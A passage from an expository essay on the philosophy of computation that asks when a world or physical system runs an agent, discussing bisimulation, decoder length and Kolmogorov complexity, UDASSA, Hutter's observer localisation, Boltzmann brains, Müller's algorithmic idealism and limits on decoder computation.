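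Bisimulation therefore covers what a system could do at every stage, which we can't learn from a single run, but it is still too weak to replace a restriction on decoders. If a relation R pairs every notebook containing n recorded 1s with the agent's state n modulo 4, each new input preserves R, so Chalmers's notebook is bisimilar to a circuit that adds. R plays the same role here as the unrestricted decoder did before.

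### What reordering costs

An alternative to forbidding loose alignments is to charge for the information they need, as the theories of the late 1990s do for decoders in general. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 steps somewhere in a run of a million ticks:

| What the address specifies | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| A starting tick | 20 |
| A starting tick and a regular interval | 30 |
| 1,000 arbitrary ticks, in order | 11,400 |
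| 1,000 arbitrary ticks, in any order | 19,900 |

Specifying a shift takes log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits however long the agent runs. The last two rows differ by log₂ 1,000! ≈ 8,500 bits, the amount needed to specify an arbitrary permutation. For the two-bit agent, that is more than four times the 2,000 bits needed to list all 1,000 states outright. A list of irregular pauses also takes many bits, but a short rule can often replace it, such as "read the cells whenever the scheduler returns to this program".

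Penalties of this kind do not rule out everything that dependence order rules out. A program that reverses a list takes only a few bits to describe, so the subtracting world would pass with almost no penalty. For an agent with a very large state, even an arbitrary permutation adds little to the description. It takes about 8.5 bits per step, while each state of a brain takes billions.

Under dust theory, most of the information needed to pick out a mind goes into locating its states. In random data, a given pattern of n bits turns up about once in every 2ⁿ places, so an address for it takes about n bits, as many as the pattern itself. Assembling the pattern from smaller fragments does not help, because every fragment needs its own address. The dust may contain Durham's mind, but directions for finding it there would be about as long as a full record of his states.

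The same arithmetic applies to space. Take a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells and an agent that occupies two of them for 1,000 steps:

| Where the decoder looks | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| One pair of neighbouring cells throughout | 20 |
| Any two cells, the same throughout | 40 |
| A pair that stays put or moves one cell at each step | 2,300 |
| Any two cells, with a new choice at each step | 40,000 |

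Steady motion requires a much simpler decoder than the third row suggests. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid world, a pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, and a decoder can follow it with a starting point and a velocity. The decoder can also be simple when the computation is scattered, if the cells stay the same. This is how it should be, because computers often store parts of one program far apart.

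*Are mental states nonlocal?* (2020) describes a computer whose bits are spread across the galaxy and processed one at a time. If this computer has mental states, it is hard to see what a momentary feeling of happiness consists in. A single bit seems too simple to support it, and the other bits are too far away for any signal to connect them at that moment. Judged by dependence order, the computer runs its program as well as a compact one does, because every update still follows the updates it needs. Relativity also gives distant events no absolute order, so "the computer's state at this moment" depends on an arbitrary choice of clock. This answers the question about computation, but someone who thinks an experience must exist at a moment still has reason to want a compactness condition as well.

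### Clock order is no guide to causation

Dependence order is easy to apply to the agent, whose program we know. It is harder to apply to a world program, because the world's events must also depend on one another in the right way, and a sequential machine, which carries out one instruction at a time, puts all its events in a single order. Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher, argues that we cannot infer causation from this order. Different sequential programs for the same world compute its events at different times. If one computer alternates between two games of Life, each tick of one game comes before some tick of the other, yet neither game affects the other.

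Intervening on the run does not settle the matter either. Leake imagines a program that runs many worlds in turn. If a change makes one world take an extra instruction, all the others run one tick late, so a tick-by-tick comparison would make the change appear to affect everything. Ignoring pauses avoids this particular error. Lamport's relation helps less than one might expect, because it counts all the events of a single process as ordered. Lamport allowed a computer's processor, memory and input channels to count as separate processes, but the processor takes part in every instruction and so links them all again.

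Leake also considered parallel models such as graph rewriting, in which a rule replaces parts of a network wherever it applies. These models would represent many independent changes as independent, but would not reveal those inside an encrypted simulation, whose causal structure is real but hidden from outsiders. Leake concluded that we need a subtler notion of dependence and suggested looking for one in simulation, bisimulation or Kolmogorov complexity, but did not define it.

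The same system can have different dependence graphs. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with four input bits. B₁ records whether the first two inputs are equal, B₂ whether the last two are, and the output C whether B₁ equals B₂. Another circuit computes B₁ and then computes the final answer, D, directly from all four inputs. A reversible recoding turns the second circuit into the first, since B₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ equals D. Because B₂ depends on two inputs and D on four, which steps are independent depends partly on which quantities we treat as the system's variables.

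### Do matched states need causal links?

The argument for requiring causal links is Chalmers's point about the videotape, which applies equally to a shuffled list of states and to a patch of dust that matches by chance. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) gives a recent version of this argument. A thrown rock's state carries information about the forces on it, but the rock computes nothing, because it has no robust physical states that represent abstract states and whose dynamics preserve the transitions between them. A device in which colliding balls carry out logical operations meets this condition.

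Egan replies that causality is only correlation between states, in which case the dust has as much of it as a computer does. *Entangled states considered as physical representations of classical algorithms* (2010) raises a related difficulty. Testing for causal links means asking about counterfactuals, which by definition did not happen, and the states of a classical deterministic system do not contain the laws by which they evolve. Lamport's relation avoids part of this problem because it uses only messages that processes actually sent, whereas relativity orders events by the signals that could have passed between them.

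A thought experiment in *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) makes the requirement look arbitrary. A machine simulates a conscious being, writing each state as a row of symbols, and then runs the simulation again below, producing identical rows. In the second run, the machine could instead compute each new row from the first run's version of the previous row. The new rows would no longer depend on one another, but the machine would read the same symbols, so it is hard to believe that the change matters. The machine could then set its stamp for each symbol by copying from the first run before doing the computation, which would leave the stamp as it was. These small changes turn the simulation into something very close to a copy without altering any symbol.

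Each change alters the dependence graph, so a defender of causal links can say that the second simulation stops being an independent run of the agent exactly where its rows stop depending on one another. Whether consciousness stops there is much less clear. At least for world programs, the objection that the laws are missing from the states can be answered, because w contains the rule that produces the run. But the verdict then depends on w as well as r. A program that prints a stored list of states could produce the same run as a program that computes them, and only the second would run the agent. Anyone who thinks that identical histories must contain identical minds will reject this.

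Two other objections to dust theory leave the question open. In the online discussion *getting over dust theory*, one participant dismisses scattered minds because nobody can interact with them. That is a good reason to ignore them in practice, but nobody interacts with the inhabitants of a sealed simulation either. Egan himself objects on empirical grounds. If every arrangement of the dust that contained observers were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in a lawful world by billions to one, yet our world is very orderly. This is evidence against counting all arrangements equally, but it does not show that any particular arrangement fails to be a mind. A theory that gives less weight to arrangements with longer addresses could accept Egan's point without requiring causal links.

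### How fine is a step?

All of these alignments assume that the agent's computation comes in definite steps. Lamport noted that an event might be the execution of a single machine instruction or a whole subprogram, depending on the application. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, argue that no precise equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm", and the size of a step is one of their main reasons.

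Their leading example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, while the version in modern textbooks divides the larger by the smaller and keeps the remainder. For 6 and 21, the version with division goes through two states, (6, 21) and (3, 6). The version with subtraction goes through (6, 21), (6, 15), (6, 9), (6, 3) and (3, 3). Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the two versions no longer differ, because the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly.

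The trace test is not symmetric between the two versions. A decoder that ignores the order within each pair finds the division trace in the subtraction run, with pauses at (6, 15) and (6, 9). The division run contains neither of these states, so a decoder looking for the subtraction trace there would have to do the missing subtractions itself. A world that works in fine steps can therefore itself run an agent that works in coarse steps, but matching a fine-step agent to a coarse-step world shifts part of the computation into the decoder.

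Skipped steps may also affect what happens next. Sangiorgi compares a program that sets X to 2 with one that sets X to 1 and then adds 1. Run alone, both leave X at 2. If another program sets X to 2 at the same time, the first still always leaves X at 2, but the second can leave it at 3, because the other program may act between its two steps. The same can happen to an agent that interacts with its world partway through a step, so its trace needs to be at least as fine as its interactions.

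No natural threshold separates one algorithm from the next. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, divides a list around a chosen element called the pivot. One variant uses the median of three elements as the pivot, and using five instead of three hardly seems to make a new algorithm. But if the number grows to cover the whole list, finding the first pivot becomes almost as hard as sorting. Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms are the same depends on one's purpose. Gurevich and Huggins make a similar point in *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder*, a reply to Lamport, who had proved that two different divisions of an algorithm into processes are equivalent.

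The coarsest kind of match requires only that inputs and outputs correspond. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) show that a universal system, one that can run any program supplied as part of its starting state, matches infinitely many different machines in this sense. If we restrict the decoder to starting states that contain a particular program, we can describe the system as a machine for that program alone. Their proof doesn't cover what happens between input and output, though they report that with more work it extends to a stricter definition.

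The trace test can avoid part of this problem because it starts from a particular agent program with fixed steps. It needs only a one-way relation between that program and a run, not a general equivalence between algorithms. The problem remains when the goal is to find a mind rather than a program. If the same person could run on two algorithms that differ as the two versions of Euclid's method do, a search for one algorithm's trace may miss worlds that contain the person. Widening the search means deciding which differences between algorithms a person could survive.

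## Charging for the length of the decoder, from the late 1990s

A lookup table that matches a rock to an agent has to contain the agent's whole trace. A decoder for a real computer can be much shorter than the trace it returns, because it only has to describe where the computer keeps its data and how it represents them. From the late 1990s, several people tried to turn this difference into a rule. One version permits only decoders below a certain length. Another permits every decoder but gives each match a weight of

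2^−(ℓ(D) + ℓ(a)),

where ℓ(D) and ℓ(a) are the lengths of the decoder and the address in bits. Only the sum matters, since a decoder can have an address built into it.

Jacques Mallah proposed a rule of this kind to repair Chalmers's account of implementation. Mallah looked for the simplest mapping from physical states to computational ones, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, instead of requiring a fixed region for each component of the agent's state. The programmer Hal Finney, who appears to have written *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin* (1999), had suggested something similar years earlier. Critics had persuaded him that it failed, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and depends on the choice of universal machine.

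### The counting bound

Short decoders are scarce. There are 2^(k+1) − 1 binary strings of at most k bits, so fewer than 2^(k+1) decoders are that short. Fix a run and a list of N addresses in it. Each decoder returns at most one string at each address, so all of them together return fewer than N × 2^(k+1) different strings. But there are 2^n strings of n bits. If n coin flips now choose the trace, the probability that some permitted decoder finds it in the run is less than

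N × 2^(k+1−n).

For a trace of 1,000 bits, decoders of at most 200 bits and 2^100 addresses, the bound is 2^−699, or about 4 × 10^−211. With the same trace and addresses, the bound reaches 1 when the limit on decoder length is raised to 899 bits. The bound is much weaker for short traces. For the ten-bit trace of the two-bit agent and a single address, limiting decoders to four bits keeps the probability below 1/32, but hardly any useful decoder is that short.

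The run must be fixed before the coins are flipped, because someone who can choose the run after seeing the trace can write the trace into it.

### Real traces are not random

An agent's trace follows from a program and its inputs, so it can have a much shorter description than a random string of the same length. Suppose the two-bit agent takes 1,000 steps and reads only 1s. It cycles through 00, 01, 10 and 11, so a very short program can print the whole trace. If a decoder containing that program fits under the length limit, it can produce the trace without using the run, and every world passes the test.

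A decoder that ignores the run needs about K(τ) bits. A match is therefore informative only if

ℓ(D) + ℓ(a) < K(τ),

preferably by a wide margin. The margin is the number of bits that the run saves.

If the agent's 1,000 inputs are instead coin flips, K(τ) is almost certainly about 1,000 bits plus the length of the agent's program, because each input can be worked out from two successive states. The counting bound then applies with n = 1,000, although the trace is about twice as long. A 200-bit decoder has almost no chance of finding this trace in a run that is independent of the inputs.

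But nearly all of the complexity in this trace comes from the inputs. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time, so however long the computation is, K(τ) cannot be much larger than the complexity of the inputs plus the length of the agent's program. A world that only stores the program and the inputs can therefore supply everything that K(τ) measures, and a short decoder can then do the agent's computation itself by running the program on the inputs. This problem led theorists to limit the decoder's computation from 2011.

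Counting the length of the address can also make the test miss a device that runs the agent, even though the device's location has no bearing on whether it does. The observable universe has a volume of about 3.6 × 10^83 litres, so picking out one litre takes about 278 bits. Suppose a device on a distant planet runs the two-bit agent for 100 steps on random inputs. Unless the agent's program is long, K(τ) is smaller than the address alone, and the match is uninformative. After 1,000 steps the match can become informative, because K(τ) has grown and the address has not. On constant inputs K(τ) hardly grows, so the device may never pass.

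Finney's worry about computability matters most for this comparison with K(τ). Anyone can verify a proposed match by running the decoder, but there is no general way to rule out a shorter program that prints the trace. A match that looks informative may therefore turn out later to be trivial. Finney thought it would be disappointing, though not fatal, if consciousness depended on an uncomputable quantity.

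### UDASSA

The weighted version grew out of a different question, which was how to make predictions if all possible universes exist. In January, Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, invited people to discuss the idea that they do. If so, any given observer is trivially in some universe, and predictions require a way to weight the universes and the observers in them. That August, Finney (1998), in *Re: Doomsday Example*, suggested using the universal prior but was unsure whether the locations of objects should add to a universe's complexity. In November, Mallah (1998), in *Re: hypotheses of everything; measure*, proposed counting the conscious computations that each program carries out as time goes to infinity. Dai objected that the resulting probabilities would be very sensitive to the kind of computer that ran the programs.

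Dai's own proposal counts the bits needed to specify both the universe and the observer's place in it. Finney later named it UD+ASSA, or *UDASSA*, in *UD + ASSA* (2005). UD stands for the universal distribution, and ASSA for the "absolute self-selection assumption" that one should think of one's present moment of experience as a random selection from all such moments. Finney called these *observer-moments*, stretches of experience too short to contain a noticeable change. If a program of n bits generates a universe, and a second program of m bits extracts an observer-moment from it, the pair contributes 2^−(n+m) to the *measure* of that observer-moment. The total measure is the sum over all programs that output the observer-moment, and a higher measure means one is more likely to have that experience.

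This sum includes programs that print the observer-moment directly. In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney wrote that he strongly suspected the two-part programs contribute more, because physical laws and directions for finding a brain can take far fewer bits than a description of the brain's state. Under this rule, a crystal or a rock contributes very little to any observer-moment.

One attraction of the rule is that it limits how much better any other computable way of assigning probabilities to observer-moments can do. According to LessWrong's *UDASSA*, this limit on the likelihood ratio depends only on how complicated the rival is. If stating the rival takes b bits, the limit is about 2^b, because the universal distribution already includes the rival with a weight of about 2^−b.

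UDASSA, however, looks for one state at a time rather than a computation, so a record of a state can match as well as a working brain. Finney saw a version of this problem early on. He remarked that a high-resolution X-ray of his brain would raise the measure of that instant of his consciousness, and asked whether he should expect to notice. In *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai (1999) replied that nobody can directly experience their own measure. Even if Dai is right, someone who wants to know whether a world runs an agent needs to distinguish the brain from the X-ray.

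The rule could instead require a whole series of states. *UDASSA*, a wiki article by Issa Rice, suggests that a decoder could locate the first state and then follow the same brain, rather than find each state afresh. This brings the rule closer to the trace test, but a film of the brain would still match.

### Hutter's observer localisation

Marcus Hutter arrived at nearly the same rule from the philosophy of physics. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, asked how to compare theories that describe ever larger universes. A program q generates the universe, and a second program s extracts one observer's data from it:

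U(s, U(q)) = o,

where U is a universal machine and o is everything the observer has seen. Among all pairs that reproduce o so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest ℓ(q) + ℓ(s). The program s does the work of both the decoder and the address.

Hutter's most extreme example, the "All-a-Carte" universe, consists of all the binary numbers written in a row: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A tiny program generates it, and it contains every finite string, including a complete record of our own universe. But as with Egan's dust, the address of a string is about as long as the string itself. For example, the two-bit agent's trace, 0001101011, appears in the number 1,131, which is 10001101011 in binary. Specifying that number takes 11 bits, one more than the trace itself.

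An observer's address in an orderly universe takes few bits to specify. Hutter estimated that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 bits pick out one of seven billion people. These 111 bits are a small addition to a theory that predicts much more than one with the observer at its centre.

Complexity can also move between the world and the decoder, and Putnam's rock is an extreme case. A model with the Earth at the centre has complicated planetary paths, but the observations are easy to read off. Putting the Sun at the centre simplifies the paths, but s then has to convert them into the view from a moving Earth. If both models fit the data perfectly, the Sun-centred model is better only if it shortens q by more than it lengthens s.

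Hutter used a video camera as a stand-in for the observer, and o is the file it records. Finding o in a universe shows that the universe contains the observer's data, but not that anything there processes that data. Hutter's rule, like UDASSA, is therefore better suited to choosing between theories of one's experience than to deciding which computations a known world carries out.

### World and claw

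Later discussions of UDASSA call the two parts of such a program the *world*, which simulates a world, and the *claw*, which extracts an observer's data from it. To reason about claws separately, one must assume that the shortest programs that output an observer's data have these two parts, and that the bits for the world are separate from the bits for the claw.

The second assumption could easily fail. For instance, a claw might reuse the world's own code as a coordinate, which would give a very short address to whatever was at that place. The trace test largely avoids this problem because the world program is given and only the decoder and address are in question.

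It is also hard to guess which claws are shortest, and the answer affects the weights. Suppose one world contains one person and an equally simple world contains ten people with the same experiences. If the claw specifies each person by an address of the same length, the second world gets ten times the weight of the first. If the claw instead picks a person at random, the ten people together get the same weight as the one person. Both instructions sound simple, and nobody has shown which is shorter on a given universal machine. Numerical estimates of UDASSA's weights therefore depend on guesses about programs that nobody has found.

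### The choice of machine

Finney's critics pointed out that someone could cheat by choosing a universal machine that makes trivial systems appear to carry out complex computations. The comparison with K(τ) rules out the crudest cheats, since a machine that prints the trace from one bit also reduces K(τ) to one bit. But it does not rule out a machine with a built-in table that maps one rock's states to the agent's. On this machine the decoder is short, while K(τ) remains large because the table is useless without the rock.

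The counting bound is a better defence. It holds for every machine chosen without knowledge of the trace. A machine with a table for a particular rock and agent violates this condition.

Lengths depend on the machine even when it wasn't chosen to favor a particular result. If switching machines changes every length by at most c bits, it changes the margin K(τ) − ℓ(D) − ℓ(a) by at most 2c. With c = 1,000, a match that saves a billion bits is informative on both machines, but the match with the two-bit agent could be informative on one and not the other. Weights are much more sensitive, because a difference of 1,000 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^1,000, or about 10^301. Which of two matches gets far more weight can therefore depend on the machine.

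Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, pointed out that this fits badly with experience. One machine might make heads more likely on the next coin flip and another might make tails more likely, and they cannot both be right. He hoped that one machine would stand out as the natural unit, but admitted that this was unlikely. A large margin is enough to exclude rocks, but a theory that treats weights as probabilities of having an experience needs the right machine.

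### Cut-offs, weights and copies

A cut-off on decoder length gives a yes-or-no answer, but its exact value is arbitrary, so a decoder of 200 bits may pass where an otherwise similar decoder of 201 bits fails. Weighting decoders by length avoids a cut-off, but then every world runs every agent to some degree, since a decoder that ignores the run and prints the trace τ always has some weight. One can correct for this by comparing the total weight of all matches with 2^−K(τ), the approximate weight of such a decoder. The QACI proposal of 2022 also weights locations by the length of the programs that find them.

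Hutter's justification of Ockham's razor connects the two approaches. Hutter treats all programs of at most L bits as equally likely. If a program of l bits runs without reading any further bits, adding arbitrary bits to the end doesn't change its output, so there are about 2^(L−l) versions of it. Shortening a program by one bit therefore doubles its share. Counting all programs equally up to a very large L thus leads to the weights 2^−l.

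The approaches differ most in how they treat copies. A cut-off requires only one match, so a second makes no difference. Under weighting, two copies with equally long addresses have twice the weight of one, which equals the weight of a single copy with an address one bit shorter. Likewise, 1,024 such copies weigh as much as a single copy with an address ten bits shorter. Even with infinitely many copies, the total weight is at most 1 if the addresses mark their own ends.

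To keep the total finite, though, some copies have to count for less than others. Suppose identical people wake up in numbered rooms, and each person's address is the room number in a standard code that uses 1 bit for the number 1, 3 bits for 2 and 19 bits for 1,000. The person in room 1 then has four times the weight of the person in room 2 and 262,144 times the weight of the person in room 1,000. If there are only two rooms, each occupant, including the one in room 2, should be 80% confident of being in room 1. A different code could give both rooms equal weight, but no code can do this for infinitely many rooms. Rice's wiki article raises a similar objection. Someone closer to a natural starting point for coordinates has a shorter address, so a person's measure may change during a walk through a park, although nothing about the person seems to become more or less real.

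A mind's weight also depends on its size. If a mind shrinks to a tenth of its length in every direction, there are 1,000 times as many places it could be, so its address grows by about ten bits and its weight falls by a factor of about 1,000. Finney accepted this consequence and predicted that if people learn to miniaturise or greatly speed up minds, we should be surprised to find ourselves as one of these minds, unless there are enough of them to make up for their lower weight. This dependence on size is implausible as a claim about computation, because shrinking a chip does not make it run its program any less.

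Quantum mechanics poses a larger problem for the weights. On the many-worlds interpretation, the universe splits at every quantum event. After M two-way splits there are 2^M branches, and a full address needs M bits to specify one of them. M could far exceed the length of a brain state, in which case a program that printed the brain state directly would be shorter. Finney considered whether most branches might somehow contain the same people, or whether quantum events might come from a short pseudorandom program in a universe that does not split. True randomness in a single universe would not avoid the problem, because the program would have to contain the random outcomes. Hutter's version also counts these outcomes, adding |log₂ P(o)| bits when a theory gives the observations probability P(o).

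Dai came up with UDASSA but, by his account in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, moved away from it before developing updateless decision theory, which evaluates policies by their consequences and does not need a probability of being a particular observer. One of his objections, in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), involves a bet whose reward goes to the player's surviving family. Suppose a computer runs the player as a simulation, someone rolls a ten-sided die, and on a 0 the computer makes 90 extra copies of the player. All the copies must guess whether the roll was 0. If every copy has equal measure, the player should be 91% confident that it was, since there are 91 copies after a 0 and one after each of the other nine results. But a player who acts on that confidence and guesses "0" wins the reward for the family on only one roll in ten, while guessing "not 0" wins it on nine. In *against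 UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), Dai also warned that an AI with this prior could never come to believe in uncomputable phenomena, whatever evidence it saw.

UDASSA found new supporters anyway. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reinvented it in 2011, apparently without knowing of Dai's version.

### Boltzmann brains

If a universe lasts long enough, chance fluctuations will occasionally assemble a brain with all the memories of an ordinary person. Physicists call this a *Boltzmann brain*. Some cosmological theories imply that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary ones, so anyone who accepts such a theory should seemingly expect to be one. Kosoy (2014), in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, answered that a Boltzmann brain has a very long address, so the hypothesis of being one is complex and gets very little weight. Kosoy doubted that this argument was original,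 and Dai had made a similar point in 1999, when he took comfort in not having the experiences of someone formed out of bouncing air molecules.

It might seem that sheer numbers could outweigh the long addresses, but they do not. Suppose a brain state of n bits comes about by chance once in every 2^n places. A universe with V places contains about V/2^n such brains. An address for each takes about log₂ V bits and so has a weight of about 1/V. Their combined weight is

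(V / 2^n) × (1 / V) = 2^−n,

however large the universe is. The address of an ordinary brain can start from a landmark such as the Big Bang. About 278 bits specify the place and another 62 the time, to within a tenth of a second. Both kinds of brain need the same decoder to turn matter into a brain state, so this cost cancels. What remains is a comparison between 2^−340 and 2^−n, and for a brain n is at least in the billions.

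The argument depends on having a landmark, such as the beginning of the universe. Without one, an ordinary brain would also need a very long address, and the relative numbers of ordinary and Boltzmann brains would matter again. The argument also depends on treating weights as probabilities of being someone. A Boltzmann brain that held together for a second would still compute during that second, however long its address, because ordinary physical causes would take it from one state to the next. Penalizing long addresses is therefore useful for predicting one's own experience, but it can miss computations that really happen.

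### Müller's reversal

*Law without law* (Müller, 2019) starts with the observer and does not assume a world, whereas UDASSA and Hutter's rule start with a world and look for an observer in it. An observer's state is a finite string of bits encoding all of the observer's memory, conscious or not, and its current observations. The single postulate is that algorithmic probability, a version of the universal prior, determines the chance P(y | x) that an observer in state x will next be in state y. This chance holds whether or not the observer believes or calculates anything. In Müller's example, an insect at the edge of a table has a high chance of next being in a state in which it experiences falling, even if it is too simple to expect a fall.

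Müller's main theorem recovers an apparent external world. Let μ be a computable law that gives probabilities to histories of observer states, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest program. The universal prior is a sum over programs that includes the program for μ, so it gives every history at least about 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. If μ generates the history, the prior's forecasts also converge to those of μ with probability 1. The observer's chances will therefore come to follow μ with a probability of at least about 2^−K(μ). This lower bound is about a million times as large for a law of 100 bits as for a law of 120 bits.

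A short program for μ may well compute some larger process and read the observer's states out of it. To the observer, an external world with simple probabilistic laws then seems to produce the experiences. The larger process corresponds to the world program, and the rule that reads out the observer's states is a decoder.

A second decoder might find another observer in the same process. The chances of what this second observer will experience next depend only on its own state, and they may differ from the chances of what the first observer will see it do. Müller proves that the two sets of chances agree in the long run under suitable conditions, which gives the observers something like a shared reality. When they disagree, Müller calls the second observer a "probabilistic zombie". So on this theory, even if a simple decoder finds an observer's states in a world, that world may not determine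 what the observer will experience.

The problem of Boltzmann brains disappears because an observer's chances depend on its present state and not on how many copies of that state exist. But the theorem concerns long histories and does not establish how quickly the chances settle. For short histories, the choice of machine can still make a large difference. Müller has since developed the approach as *algorithmic idealism*, which replaces "What is the world like?" with "What should I expect to experience next?" as the basic question. On this view, whether a world runs an agent matters only insofar as it affects what the agent should expect to experience next.

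## Limiting how much the decoder may compute, from 2011

A limit on the decoder's length does not exclude Chalmers's notebook, which only records the agent's inputs. Suppose a world keeps such a list of 1,000 coin flips, which are the two-bit agent's inputs. The short decoder that counts the 1s modulo 4 works like this on the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1:

| World's list | Number of 1s | Decoded state |
|---|---|---|
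| empty | 0 | 00 |
| 1 | 1 | 01 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 11 |

A 100-bit decoder saves at least 900 bits relative to K(τ). If we judge the decoder by its length, this counterfactually correct match is strong evidence that the world runs the agent, even though nothing in the world performs addition.

The decoder's running time reflects the missing work. After t inputs the decoder reads t bits, so over the whole trace it reads 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 bits, while the agent performs 1,000 additions. A decoder that kept a running total would be faster, but it would perform the same 1,000 additions as the agent. If the world instead contains a circuit that keeps the total in two cells, the decoder only has to read those cells. The decoder that adds up the inputs and the one that reads the total may be about equally long, because the instruction to add up a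 list takes few bits however long the list is.

### Aaronson's waterfall

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) answered the argument about rocks and walls by asking how much work the object saves. His example is a waterfall that appears to run a chess program when its initial and final states are suitably labeled, much as Putnam's rock appears to run any automaton.

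To get chess moves from the waterfall, someone would have to translate a position into an initial state, let the water fall, and translate the final state into a move. Aaronson thought it overwhelmingly likely that any such translation would solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectured that for every chess algorithm that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. The conjecture depends on which ways of writing down the waterfall's states count as reasonable, because an encoding can contain the answer. Factoring, for example, becomes trivial if every number is written as a list of its prime factors.

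Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they compare problems. They call a problem complete for a class if an algorithm that can consult a solver for it can solve every other problem in the class. For P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, this definition makes every problem complete if the algorithm may itself take polynomial time, because it can ignore the solver and do all the work. Theorists therefore usually require a weaker algorithm, such as one in LOGSPACE, whose working memory grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson concluded that calling a waterfall equivalent to a chess program is meaningful only if the translation between them uses a model of computation too weak to simulate the waterfall or play chess by itself.

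Limiting the decoder to LOGSPACE is not strict enough for the two-bit agent. Adding up the list modulo 4 takes two bits of memory, so a LOGSPACE decoder can run the agent on the recorded inputs. The decoder's limit has to depend on the agent's computation. One way to apply Aaronson's idea is to find the least computation needed to produce the trace from the inputs alone, and to accept a match only if reading the trace from the run takes substantially less. The list then fails because it contains only the inputs.

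Complexity classes also describe families of problems whose size grows without limit, while a trace is a single finite object. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes perhaps 10^60 steps, which this theory counts as easy because the number is constant. Chess on an n × n board takes exponential time. The same question can belong to several families. Deciding whether 432,150 is composite is an instance of a problem that people find hard, but also of the trivial problem of deciding whether large numbers ending in 0 are composite. Using a complexity class as a limit therefore requires treating the agent as a member of a family, and the choice of family can change the result. Counting actual steps avoids this choice but makes the result depend on the machine.

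### Five possible limits

A good limit should rule out the list of inputs but allow an ordinary computer. Compressed data are another useful test, because a decoder may need a lot of computation to unpack them.

The most direct rule requires the decoder to do less work per step than the agent. This excludes the list, but it also excludes many real computers if the agent is small. One step of the two-bit agent takes three logic gates. If a fault-tolerant computer stores each of the agent's bits in three copies and settles disagreements by majority vote, reading the two bits takes about eight gates. The rule works better for an agent that does billions of operations per step, such as a program that examines many chess positions before each move. Even then, the result depends on how finely we divide the program into steps, because the decoder may do less work per step when the steps are smaller.

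A limit on total time leaves more room for a decoder that has to search for the agent's memory once and can then read it quickly. But every decoder has to write out the trace, and for the two-bit agent this takes about as long as computing it. The limit can distinguish running the agent from recording it only if computing the agent's states takes much longer than writing them down.

Constant-depth circuits give better results for small agents. In these circuits, signals pass through a fixed number of layers of gates however long the input is, although each gate may have many inputs and the number of gates may grow polynomially. Ajtai and, independently, Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the early 1980s that these circuits cannot determine whether a list contains an odd number of 1s. The agent's low bit records this, so no constant-depth decoder can extract the agent from lists of unlimited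 length. The majority vote needs only two layers. But the limit works here partly because this agent happens to track whether the number of 1s is odd. If an agent remembered only whether it had ever read a 1, a decoder could extract it from the list with a single OR gate.

*Finite-state translation* allows a decoder that reads the run once, from start to finish, and has a fixed number of internal states. With four states, the decoder can be the two-bit agent itself, so the list passes. With fewer states, the list fails, because the decoder must distinguish four possible totals to get the next one right. Requiring the decoder to have fewer states than the agent would therefore exclude the list. It would also exclude some ordinary computers, because a decoder that reads once with little memory cannot restore the order of an agent's data after an operating system has moved it around.

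Leonid Levin's measure of complexity combines length and time in a single sum,

ℓ(D) + log₂ t(D),

where t(D) is the number of steps the decoder takes. If the list's decoder has 100 bits and takes 500,500 steps, its score is about 119. A decoder that is equally long but takes only 2,000 steps to read two cells a thousand times has a score of about 111. The difference of 8 bits is negligible beside the complexity of the trace, so the list passes easily. Levin's sum does have one advantage over Kolmogorov complexity. We can in principle compute the lowest score for any trace by running programs with increasing time limits, which answers Finney's worry about uncomputability.

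When memory is compressed, what a decoder reads can matter more than how much it computes. Suppose a world saves space by storing only the change from each of the agent's states to the next. For the trace 00, 01, 10, 10, 11, the changes are 1, 1, 0, 1, which are also the inputs. The compressed memory and the list of inputs are then the same string, so no limit on a decoder that reads only this string can distinguish them. However, a computer that keeps its memory compressed normally unpacks a state before it computes the next one. If the decoder may read the run just after a state is unpacked, it does not need to unpack the state itself.

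Some programs don't compute every step of the world they simulate. HashLife, a fast method for simulating the Game of Life, stores each repeated pattern once, along with what it turns into, so it can skip many generations. If an agent lives in the skipped generations, some of its states never occur in the run, and the decoder would have to compute them. It seems right for a test to exclude the agent's skipped steps, even though the world ends up in the state those steps would have produced.

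| Limit | List of inputs | Ordinary computer | Compressed memory, never unpacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less work per step than the agent | Fails | Passes if the agent's steps are large | Fails if unpacking costs more than a step |
| Less total time than the agent | Fails | Passes if the agent does much work per state | Fails if unpacking takes too long |
| Constant-depth circuits | Fails for the two-bit agent | Passes if the data are easy to locate | Usually fails |
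| Fewer internal states than the agent | Fails for the two-bit agent | Passes if the data are in order | Depends on the method |
| Low sum of length and log time | Passes | Passes | Passes |

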